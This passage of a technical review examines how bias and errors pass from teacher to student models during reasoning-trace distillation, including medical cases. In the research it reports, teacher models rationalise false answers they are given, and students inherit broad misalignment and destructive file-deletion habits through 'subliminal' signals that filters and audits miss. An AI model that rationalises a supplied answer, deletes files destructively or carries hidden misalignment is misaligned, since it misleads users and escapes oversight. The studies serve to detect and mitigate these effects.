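|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase naming the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Phrase naming the wrong disease | 604 | 2.6% | 10.6% | 9.6% |

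Deleting the phrases gained about 48 correct answers in the bottom row and 19 in the top row, but lost 20 in the middle. The net gain is 47 answers in 2,000, or 2.4 percentage points. Singh and colleagues suggest that correct phrases may have helped the unfiltered student, and that the text search could not identify which phrases a student would later get right. They also warn that the 74 cases may simply have been easier. Another reason to discount the loss in the middle row is that the grouping depends on what the unfiltered student happened to write. That student's lucky guesses fall in this row, so a second run of the same student would probably score below 77%.

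The bottom row suggests a simpler reason for the small gain. Even without the phrase, the filtered student got 89% of those cases wrong, and the teacher did no better. So the unfiltered student usually wrote a false "ground truth" about a case it couldn't have diagnosed anyway. Its drop from 20.5% to 2.6% overstates the damage, because the other two models also did worse on these cases. On the same 604 cases, it scored about 8 points lower than the filtered student.

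ZebraMap is also an odd test of diagnosis. A simple word-matching search, which returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case, got 39.4% right, twice the score of the best model. The filtered student's lead over the teacher came from diseases with many training cases. On the quarter of diseases with the fewest, the teacher scored slightly higher, 14.8% against the student's 13.3%.

The experiment has no student trained on traces that the same teacher wrote without the label, so it measures the harm from the leaked phrase but not from the backward reasoning around it. Telling the teacher not to mention the label also leaves the backward reasoning unaddressed. In *VITAL* (2026), a medical imaging project, the teacher receives an image with the relevant area marked, and its prompt forbids any mention of markings, labels or ground truth. That should stop a student from inventing labels,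 but the hidden guidance can still shape the argument, as it did in Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, where a cue influenced traces that never mentioned it.

### Giving the teacher a false answer

In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a teacher's reasoning depends on the answer in its prompt. They replaced the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, had the teacher write a full trace, and counted how often the trace ended in that wrong answer. This should happen more often when a teacher rationalises, meaning that it builds a justification for the answer it was given instead of working the problem out.

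A teacher will sometimes pick the false answer by accident. If it normally gets a share $a$ of the questions right, and each question has $C$ options, its mistakes should land on any particular wrong option at a rate of

$$
\text{chance rate} = \frac{1-a}{C-1}
$$

For a teacher that is 52.7% accurate on questions with four options, this is 0.473 / 3, or 15.8%. As a check, Ma's team gave the same questions to a second teacher, which had learned the task in training and whose prompt had no place for an answer.

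| Share of traces ending in the false answer | Science (44 questions) | Biology (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher shown the false answer | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Chance rate given for that teacher | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Teacher shown no answer | 15.9% | 12.5% |

In one example, the correct option was C, but the prompt gave A as the answer. The teacher model argued that A was correct and that this ruled out the other three options.

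With 44 questions, the margin of error on the Science result is about 15 points either way. The chance rate of 13.3% also looks too low. It implies a teacher that gets 60% of the questions right, but the same 1.7-billion-parameter model gets only 29.3% of the Science questions right without help. At that accuracy, the chance rate would be about 24%, and the answer-shown teacher would still be 35 points above it.

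This excess measures rationalisation, because the reasoning in those traces supported the supplied answer and would have reached a different one without it. It doesn't prove that traces written towards a true answer contain errors. It may also be reasonable for a weak model to rely on an answer that its prompt presents as correct. But if the model would have argued for a wrong option just as readily, its trace gives the student little practice in choosing between options.

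A stronger teacher might be less likely to accept false answers, though in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test even GPT-5.4 often accepted one stated without support. Developers can easily test their own teacher with the wrong options from any multiple-choice exam.

### The student takes on a style of reasoning

In the chemistry experiment, Aneesh and colleagues counted backtracking phrases, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", in the teacher's traces and in the student's output before and after training.

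| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original student (Qwen3-8B) | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after distillation | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Same student after two rounds of training on its own answers | 14.6% | 0.33 |

The distilled student's style almost exactly matched that of its training data. Its accuracy on the task rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, and to 42.8% after the two further rounds. When the prompt asked the distilled student to consider alternatives, it backtracked about 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

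When Aneesh's team told the distilled student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the student abandoned 31.0% of its correct answers and corrected only 6.3% of its wrong ones. After a neutral request to review its answers, it abandoned 5.7% of the correct ones. The original student solved too few reactions for a useful comparison, so these figures don't show that distillation caused the problem.

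Aneesh and colleagues give two possible reasons for the lack of backtracking in the teacher's traces but do not separate their effects. Kimi K3 had access to the product, and it was also instructed to write a concise account of 150 to 300 words under fixed headings. They add that nobody has yet checked the phrase count against human judgements of real reconsideration.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied only the first of these causes. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

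| What the model saw | Uncertainty words per answer | Average length in tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 182.5 | 13,054 | 30% |
| A solution without the thinking behind it | 159.8 | 12,036 | 78% |
| A solution with all its thinking | 8.8 | 1,873 | 98% |

Seeing the complete reasoning removed nearly all the expressed doubt, while seeing only the written-up solution removed little. Kimi K3 received only the product, without reasoning, which is closer to the middle row. If chemistry works like mathematics, asking for a short structured account probably removed more doubt than showing the product did. This is a guess, since the subjects and models differ. Generating a second set of traces with the same prompt but the product hidden would test it directly.

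Training on reasoning traces that express less uncertainty can make a model less accurate. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the first copy 51.0% and the second 20.2%. Filtering out wrong answers would have removed nothing from either training set. In a separate test, they penalised uncertainty words during reinforcement learning and accuracy also fell, which suggests that these words help the model catch mistakes.

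Confident, short reasoning is not always worse. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with only six question types, where a similar method raised accuracy while reducing expressions of doubt. They think doubt matters more when the problems vary widely. Aneesh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter student on the same Kimi K3 traces, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, above the teacher's 57.4%. Before training, the student often ran out of space to finish its reasoning, so the concise style probably helped. Encouraging doubt is not enough on its own either. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), pushing a student away from a teacher that could see the solution helped briefly, then produced long text without useful reasoning.

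### Revising a diagnosis

None of these experiments gave a model a patient whose findings arrive in stages, so the effect on a clinical model can only be inferred. If a teacher is given the diagnosis of heart block for the patient with epilepsy who collapses, it is unlikely to consider a seizure seriously and then reject it, because it can go straight to the ECG. Thousands of such traces would teach the student to connect findings with diagnoses, but would contain few examples of abandoning a diagnosis.

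In use, a clinician might describe the collapse and the epilepsy first and add the heart tracing ten minutes later. The student would then have to detect that its first diagnosis no longer fits. It might keep diagnosing a seizure even if the teacher, working without the answer, would have changed the diagnosis. The chemistry results suggest that the student could also make the opposite error, dropping a correct diagnosis because a colleague objects without giving evidence.

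The closest clinical evidence comes from the rare-disease students. The filtered student used 0.15 self-correcting phrases per answer, compared with 0.28 for the teacher working without labels. The unfiltered student used 0.83, but Singh and colleagues think the extra phrases came from arguing with labels it had invented. Counting these phrases therefore can't show whether a model revises well. A better test would present each case in stages and compare how often the student changes its diagnosis after a decisive finding and after an unsupported objection.

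Developers could also generate some traces the way the Stanford course teaches, by giving the teacher model the findings in their original order and hiding the diagnosis. For cases the teacher can't solve that way, developers can still show it the answer, as long as they mark those traces so they can later train a student model without them.

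## Filtering the traces and what gets through

A teacher can generate tens of thousands of traces, far more than clinicians could read, so developers filter them automatically. The usual answer filter checks only the final answer, so visible mistakes in the reasoning can get through. *OctoMed* (2025) applies this filter to medical training data. In experiments outside medicine, students have also picked up a teacher's trait from text in which neither people nor software could find any sign of it.

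### Right answer, wrong reasoning

In the MedQA question about pain on urination, the man's urine contains white blood cells but a culture grows nothing. Suppose the teacher's trace rules out tuberculosis because it would have grown in the culture, and then picks chlamydia. The answer is correct, so the filter keeps the trace. But tuberculosis does not grow in a routine urine culture, and white cells with a negative culture are a classic reason to suspect it. A student trained on this trace could learn to dismiss tuberculosis in patients whose results should raise suspicion of it.

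Jiang and colleagues found false exclusions of this kind in their audit. They explain that the model may recover from the error in later steps, or that the false claim may concern an option that was wrong anyway. Calculations have the same problem. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes a model that made up several intermediate steps of a medical calculation and still produced the correct final value.

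Lucky guesses also pass. Suppose a teacher solves a share $s$ of four-option questions by sound reasoning and guesses evenly on the rest. Among the traces that pass the filter, the share based on a guess is

$$
\frac{(1-s)/4}{s+(1-s)/4}
$$

Suppose a teacher reasons soundly to the correct answer with probability $s$ and otherwise guesses evenly among four options. Among the traces that pass a check of the final answer, about 6% are faulty on easy questions, with $s = 0.8$, and 50% on hard ones, with $s = 0.2$. Real teachers don't guess evenly, and open-ended diagnoses are harder to guess correctly, but the faulty traces will still tend to be concentrated in the hard questions. A developer who keeps sampling a hard question until one trace passes will collect more of them.

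The filter can also hide a cognitive bias. A teacher might answer "seizure" whenever a patient with epilepsy collapses. If 70 of 100 such patients had a seizure and 30 had a heart problem, the teacher gets 70 right. The filter discards the 30 failures and keeps 70 traces that go straight from the history to the diagnosis without considering the heart, so the student's training data contains no case in which the shortcut fails.

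### Checking each step

Some developers check the reasoning as well as the answer. *RareDxR1* (2026), a project on rare-disease diagnosis, compares every trace with a collection of facts extracted from medical sources, each stored as two terms and the relation between them. This check could catch the false claim about tuberculosis if the collection includes the relevant fact, but it would not catch the epilepsy shortcut, because every sentence in those traces could be true.

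Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, tried to measure how much each reasoning step contributes. They had Qwen3-32B, an open model, write numbered steps for general medical questions, questions about research abstracts, and assessments of how ill elderly patients were. They also deliberately damaged some traces, for example by shuffling the steps or multiplying numbers by a factor between 2 and 10. This produced about 87,000 traces containing 349,000 steps.

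A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, rated each trace. Its ratings went into a quality score from 0 to 1 that rises with coherence and cited evidence and falls with unsupported claims. Agreement with the correct answer makes up only a tenth of the positive part of the score.

The filter measures a step's contribution by comparing the scores of two traces that are identical except for one extra step at the end of the second. If the trace with steps A, B and C scores 0.70 and the one with A, B, C and D scores 0.82, step D contributes +0.12. The filter labels each step by this contribution and by how well the whole trace agrees with the correct answer.

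| Label | Change in quality score | Trace's agreement with the correct answer | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key driver | +0.05 or more | 0.8 or more | 15.3% |
| Effective | Less than +0.05 | 0.8 or more | 58.9% |
| Detrimental | Below −0.02 | Any | 18.5% |
| Hallucinatory | +0.05 or more | Below 0.8 | 7.3%, together with invalid |
| Invalid | Less than +0.05 | Below 0.8 | See above |

The hallucinatory steps are the most worrying for a developer, because they make a trace look better while leading it toward the wrong answer. They were especially common at the second step, where they made up 22% of the total and key drivers made up 47%. Zhu and colleagues think the direction of a trace is usually set at that point.

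They also sorted whole traces into three groups.

| Group | Share of traces | Unsupported claims | Quality score | Agreement with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 82.0% | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Coherent but wrong | 12.4% | 0.425 | 0.942 | 0.371 |
| Low quality | 5.5% | 0.826 | 0.131 | 0.175 |

The coherent but wrong traces scored almost as high on quality as the best ones, although they contained about fifteen times as many unsupported claims. A filter that kept every trace with a quality score above 0.9 would let most of these traces through. An ordinary answer filter would remove most of them because their conclusions are wrong, so the two checks work better together. The 12.4% figure does not estimate how often a teacher makes this kind of mistake, because the collection includes the deliberately damaged traces.

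The quality score has a more serious weakness for medicine. Inserting irrelevant steps into a trace or swapping in reasoning from another question lowered the score by 27–51%, but multiplying the trace's numbers or deleting key points lowered it by only 4–7%. A trace that recommends ten times the right dose could therefore keep a high score.

Zhu and colleagues warn that invented medical knowledge can get past the judge when it is internally consistent. Three geriatricians reviewed 300 traces, and two of their rankings agreed moderately with the automatic score. Agreement was lower on invented claims, the fault a filter most needs to catch. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on randomly chosen traces, so their study can't show whether step filtering produces a better student.

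Their advice to keep traces to three or four steps also calls for some caution. Quality fell sharply in longer traces, but a strict limit could also remove the steps where a model reconsiders its work, which helped Kim and colleagues' model catch its mistakes in mathematics.

### Subliminal learning

A text search can delete a phrase the developer knows about, as it did with "ground truth" in the rare-disease experiment. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait even when nothing in the text seems related to it.

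In the main experiment, researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the lists and asked it about its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the same model without this training. Students of teachers without the preference showed no such increase.

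Results were similar for other animals, for trees, and for a harmful trait. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on numbers it generated also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

In the experiment closest to medical distillation, a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning traces for mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only those with correct answers and no visible misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Language models asked to detect the hidden traits could not do so reliably, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples by hand.

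However, students often pick up little of a teacher's bias from reasoning traces. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave an animal preference to five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and had them solve school mathematics problems. They kept only the correct solutions, removed mentions of the animal, and trained copies of each model on the rest. The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 points on average. Most of this increase came from Gemma 3, which gained 13.3 points, while the other four models gained between 0.3 and 1.1.

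Cloud and colleagues found that transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both came from the same earlier version. Their April 2026 *Nature* article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

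### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$. Learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, so they become $\theta_0 + \Delta$. On some unrelated input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student, still at $\theta_0$, tries to close that gap. With a squared-error loss and step size $\eta$, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. To see whether this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

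$$
\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

The result is never negative, so the student cannot move away from the teacher. This holds even when the input is unrelated to the trait.

The same thing happens in a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its answer to an unrelated question is $a + b$, and the strength of its trait is $a$. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0). The teacher then learns the trait and moves to (0.2, 0), so its answer to the unrelated question becomes 0.2. The student learns to give that answer by raising both weights equally, to (0.1, 0.1), which gives it half the teacher's trait strength.

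If the student had started at (0.1, 0.3) instead, its answer would have been 0.4. To match the teacher's answer of 0.2, it would have lowered both weights by 0.1, and the trait would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers gave the network 20 extra outputs with no assigned meaning, trained the teacher on digits, and then trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student read 75.2% of digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not, about the same as guessing.

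The theorem covers a single small training step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the pull towards the teacher at each one is weak and noisy. The theorem also doesn't predict how much of a trait will show up in the student's behaviour.

### Agents that delete files

Some student models learn from trajectories, which are reasoning traces that also include actions and their outcomes. A clinical trajectory might record which tests a model ordered and the results. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for hidden transfer in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

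Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results in a log. They discarded every plan that used a deletion tool or any of 25 word patterns such as "remove" and "purge". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

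Some of that increase was unrelated to deletion. The teacher's plans were also very short, usually 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model, and a student that learns to act immediately may delete a file before checking it. To separate the two effects, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. Its student is the format-matched control. They also tested the models in an environment that allowed investigation before action.

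| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Runs ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When the models had to respond with a single plan, even training on random harmless data raised the rate of destructive actions by 15 points. This generic effect nearly vanished when the models could investigate before acting, but the first action of the deletion-prone teacher's student was still destructive 20 points more often than that of the format-matched control. That 20-point difference is the better estimate of the effect of the teacher's bias.

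The 35.5% average comes from three training runs with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The lowest is barely above the format-matched control's average. When the researchers added a language model to audit the training data, it removed only one of 1,200 plans, which contained a purge command that the word filter had missed. With that plan removed, the rate in the lowest run rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. The result from a single distilled student is therefore weak evidence of how much bias its teacher passed on.

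The filter may have leaked information too. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans, and some tasks disappeared from the training set. The student could in principle have learned from what was missing. In medicine, an answer filter could similarly remove most cases of the diseases that a teacher gets wrong. But larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also picked up the trait even though the filter kept most of their data, so transfer doesn't require heavy filtering.

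One result conflicts with the shared-base condition. When the Llama teacher trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the destructive rate averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. The rates in the three runs were 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one was well below the original model's. Dang and colleagues had no format-matched control for Qwen, and the 9-point increase is smaller than the one random harmless training produced in Llama. In a separate test, the same pairing raised a preference for one file-permission command from 0% to 45%. That result is harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single pass over 20 tasks.

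### How the signal travels

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers cats and one that prefers owls would usually continue the list "285, 574" with the same number, but occasionally the first writes 384 where the second would write 391. Divergence tokens make up about 5–18% of the tokens. Training only on them still transferred the preference, while training only on the other tokens transferred little or none.

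The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only their frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but 5–36% in OLMo models, where the order or context of the numbers must matter more.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how such small differences add up during training. For each response $r$, they measured how much likelier the model finds it when its instructions contain the bias:

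$$
G = \log P(r \mid \text{biased instructions}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instructions})
$$

If a list of numbers has a probability of 0.012 under the biased instructions and 0.010 under the neutral ones, $G$ is the log of their ratio, $\log 1.2$, or about 0.18. A biased teacher's responses have a positive $G$ on average because the biased instructions produced them. Each response pushes the student slightly along a trait direction, which is the difference inside the model between following the biased instructions and following the neutral ones.

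The effect of one example on the student is hard to detect. The correlation between $G$ and the student's movement after one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu, Dong and colleagues grouped examples by $G$ and trained for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average $G$ and the student's drift was between 0.77 and 0.85. This helps explain why people find nothing when they inspect traces one at a time, since the bias lies in small tendencies across thousands of traces.

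Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add nearly the same quantity to its own. But for four of the animals they tried, adding such a quantity directly did not induce a preference, and students did not learn the preference from the numbers either.

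### Countermeasures

Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed it, even when the biased teacher still wrote the responses. Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers also usually suppressed the effect, although both teachers had the same hidden preference.

Rewriting the responses is less reliable, especially if the biased teacher does it. Gisler and colleagues had a model biased toward dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model rated as faithful. A student trained on them chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that paraphrased data often transmitted the trait.

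Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with what they call liminal training. They added a penalty to the loss when the student's next-token probabilities moved away from those of the original student. The penalty was strongest in the first of three passes through the data and then faded to zero. In the mathematics experiment, liminal training cut the average rise in the animal preference from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students kept most of their improvement in accuracy (22.2 points instead of 23.0), although one Llama model lost 7 points of its improvement. Developers can use the method without knowing which trait to look for, but it keeps the student close to its original state, which would tend to preserve any biases the student already had.

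Liu, Dong and colleagues penalised only movement along a trait direction they had measured beforehand. This cut misaligned responses in a Qwen student from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Developers of a clinical model could use the teacher's bias profile to choose which directions to measure, but the penalty would not protect against a bias that nobody had tested for. Filters and audits that miss accidental transfer could also miss deliberately poisoned data.

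### What this means for clinical models

Li and colleagues included medical text in one comparison. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats, had it respond to three kinds of prompt, and trained copies of the model on the responses.

| Prompts given to the teacher | Student answers naming cats |
|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | 90.8% |
| Random words | 63.1% |
| Medical questions | 34.3% |
| None (original model) | 3.2% |

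They argue that medical text exercises a narrower part of the model than random input does. The medical result is still ten times the baseline, but some of the transfer may have come from visible references to cats. The teacher had instructions to show its love of cats in its answers, and the filter removed only responses containing "cat" or "cats", so a mention of kittens could have survived. The experiment also covered only one trait in one model, and the medical prompts were short factual questions rather than patient cases.

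The main reason to expect less hidden transfer in medicine is that the teacher and student often come from different model families. Jiang's team paired DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-8B, and Aneesh's chemistry student models learned from Kimi K3. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested every pairing of three families. They gave each student the number lists from each teacher that were expected to influence it most. The table shows how often the students then preferred owls.

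| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

When the teacher and student came from different model families, preferences stayed at or near the roughly 1% that untrained Qwen and Llama models showed. The rate of misaligned responses was 45.2% when both teacher and student were Qwen models and below 1% in every mixed pairing.

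Transfer can also occur between model families. Tang and colleagues found it between small Pythia and OLMo models with different architectures and training data, but it was rare and weak. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs beat every control, with a median gain of 35.3 points. Across architectures, 14% of runs did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

A developer has to check which base model a teacher was built on, because the maker's name can be misleading. The rare-disease teacher came from DeepSeek but was built on a Llama model. Singh's team happened to choose a Qwen student, but a student built on the same Llama model would have met the condition for subliminal learning.

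Training on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text carries more risk. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical skill from its teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, but learned nothing useful from the text alone. Medical projects mostly train on text, but those that use probabilities will tend to pair models from one family because those models use the same tokens.

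None of these experiments tested anchoring or a demographic bias. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the student mostly picks up the concept, such as cats, largely regardless of whether the teacher loves or hates them. A clinical bias is more like a rule, such as giving too much weight to an early suggestion or ordering fewer tests for women. In the nearest test, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things mainly when a certain phrase was present. Its students did not inherit the rule, but the teacher had learned it only partially, so the result is weak evidence that such rules don't transfer.

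A student can learn a bias that is visible in the teacher's traces even if the two models have different base models. For example, if the traces repeatedly diagnose a seizure from a history of epilepsy without mentioning cardiac causes, a student trained on them can learn to do the same.

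## Training the student: when bias is copied, reduced or amplified

A student's bias can be the same as its teacher's, smaller or larger. For a student that predicts a single number, simple arithmetic explains most of these outcomes. Researchers have tested that arithmetic mainly on classifiers, which sort images or sentences into fixed categories. There is less evidence on language models that learn from reasoning traces.

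### Why more data does not remove a copied error

Suppose, as an invented example, that 35% of women who come to an emergency department with certain symptoms are having a heart attack. The teacher's estimates of their risk vary from trace to trace but average 0.20. Its estimates for men with the same symptoms and the same risk average 0.35. Each estimate $t_i$ for a woman has three parts:

$$
t_i = r + b + e_i
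$$

Here $r$ is the true risk (0.35), $b$ is the systematic error (−0.15), and $e_i$ is a random error that averages zero. If a student learns the average of $n$ estimates, and the random errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its expected squared error is

$$
b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}
$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\sigma = 0.10$, the student is typically off by 0.180 after one estimate, 0.1503 after 100 and 0.1500 after 10,000. The student converges to 0.20, and more traces from the same teacher won't change that.

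Training the student partly on true patient outcomes reduces the bias. If the teacher estimates a risk of 0.35 and the true risk is 0.20, giving true outcomes half the training weight teaches the student a risk of 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.275, which halves the bias. With a share $\lambda$ of the weight on true outcomes, the remaining bias is $(1-\lambda)b$, where $b$ is the teacher's bias. To bring the student within 0.02 of the true risk, true outcomes would need about 87% of the weight.

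*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this formula for image classifiers. The teachers' predictions clustered in a few regions instead of covering the full range of possibilities. After distillation, the students' predictions were closer to where the formula places them than the predictions of models trained without a teacher were. The training signal that passes on this bias also carries the teacher's knowledge, and distillation raised accuracy on all 11 datasets. Kang and colleagues regard the inherited structure as mostly helpful.

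The answer key covers only the end of each reasoning trace. If 5 of a trace's 500 tokens state the answer, the key directly determines 1% of the tokens the student is trained to predict, and the teacher generated the rest.

How biased the trained student appears also depends on how the software picks words from it. Suppose the teacher names anxiety as the most likely cause in 70% of its traces for one patient, and the student learns that proportion exactly. If the software samples words according to the student's probabilities, the student names anxiety 70% of the time, but if it always picks the most likely word, the student names anxiety every time and looks more biased than its teacher. Always picking the most likely word would also hide a bias that affected only 30% of the traces.

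### Training on the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, change what the teacher has to estimate. Instead of supplying answers for the student to match, it estimates the student's errors, known in statistics as residuals. The method needs some cases with known outcomes, and it works in rounds:

1. On the cases with known outcomes, subtract the outcome from the student's prediction to get its error.
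2. Fit the teacher to predict those errors from the details of the case.
3. Use the fitted teacher to estimate the student's errors on new cases, whose outcomes nobody knows.
4. Subtract some or all of the estimated error from the student's predictions, refit the student to the corrected values, and repeat.

To see why this helps, suppose the heart attack teacher's estimate is always four-sevenths of the true value, whatever quantity it is estimating. Statistical models that smooth their data heavily behave roughly like this. The student starts at zero, and each round subtracts the full estimated error.

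| Round | Student's actual error | Teacher's estimate of it | Student's new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.350 | −0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | −0.150 | −0.086 | 0.286 |
| 3 | −0.064 | −0.037 | 0.322 |
| 4 | −0.028 | −0.016 | 0.338 |

Direct matching would stop at 0.20, the result of round 1. Each later round applies the same biased teacher to a smaller error, so the teacher's bias does less damage each time.

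Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be permanent. For some prediction problems, direct matching keeps a minimum error however many labelled cases the teacher learns from and however carefully the developer tunes the student. On the same problems, the squared error of their method falls in proportion to

$$
n^{-2\beta/(2\alpha+1)}
$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled cases, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly fine detail fades out in the labelled and the new cases. If both equal 1, a thousand times more cases cut the squared error a hundredfold. They also prove that no method could do better at this with the same data, apart from a constant factor.

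The result depends on the kind of bias. If a teacher subtracted 0.15 from every estimate, including its estimates of the student's errors, the rounds would stop only when the student was 0.15 too high, at 0.50. Such a fixed offset is unlikely in their setting because the teacher is refitted in every round, but developers who use a large language model as the teacher usually prompt it without refitting it.

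Yamamoto and Wainwright also tested the method on photographs in ten categories. They made the teachers biased by using very small networks, then pixelated or distorted the images that the student had to classify. Direct matching did slightly better with mild corruption, but their method outperformed it as the corruption increased. On the distorted images, the method's advantage was larger with the more biased teacher. A clinical developer would therefore have most reason to consider it when the student's patients differ a lot from the patients with known outcomes. The experiments covered regression and classification, and the students wrote no reasoning.

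Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, extend the idea to models that write text token by token. They assume that software can check answers to one set of questions, but not to the questions the student is meant for. In each round, the method cuts off a teacher's answer at a random point and compares the teacher's next token with the student's alternative. A separate reference model picks one of the two tokens and finishes the answer, which the software scores. The scores gradually correct a copy of the teacher, and the student learns from the corrected copy.

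They prove that this student approaches the best one its design allows, while a student trained to match the teacher directly can keep a fixed error even when the teacher is better than every possible student. The proof uses simplified models and assumes the same correction works for both sets of questions, but a correction learned from exam questions might not work for hospital notes.

### Debiased teachers and their students

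Another approach is to remove the bias from the teacher before distillation. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether the student keeps the improvement. They studied spurious cues, which usually point to the right answer but have nothing to do with it. In one of their image datasets, water birds mostly appear against water, so a model can score well by relying on the background, but it then fails on a water bird photographed on land.

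The study compared eight debiasing methods with ordinary training on language and image classifiers of several sizes, repeating every experiment three times. Its main measure is the spurious gap, which is a model's accuracy on ordinary test examples minus its accuracy on examples where a spurious cue points to the wrong answer. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary examples and 70% on misleading ones has a gap of 20 points.

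Students often relied more on spurious cues than their teachers did. Debiasing carried over to the student best when the two models were similar in size, and a larger teacher sometimes made the student more biased. With the smallest student and ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with the next size up raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Cheng and colleagues then tried three remedies:

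- **Better data:** they trained both teacher and student on data with weaker spurious cues, such as image sets with equal numbers from each subgroup.
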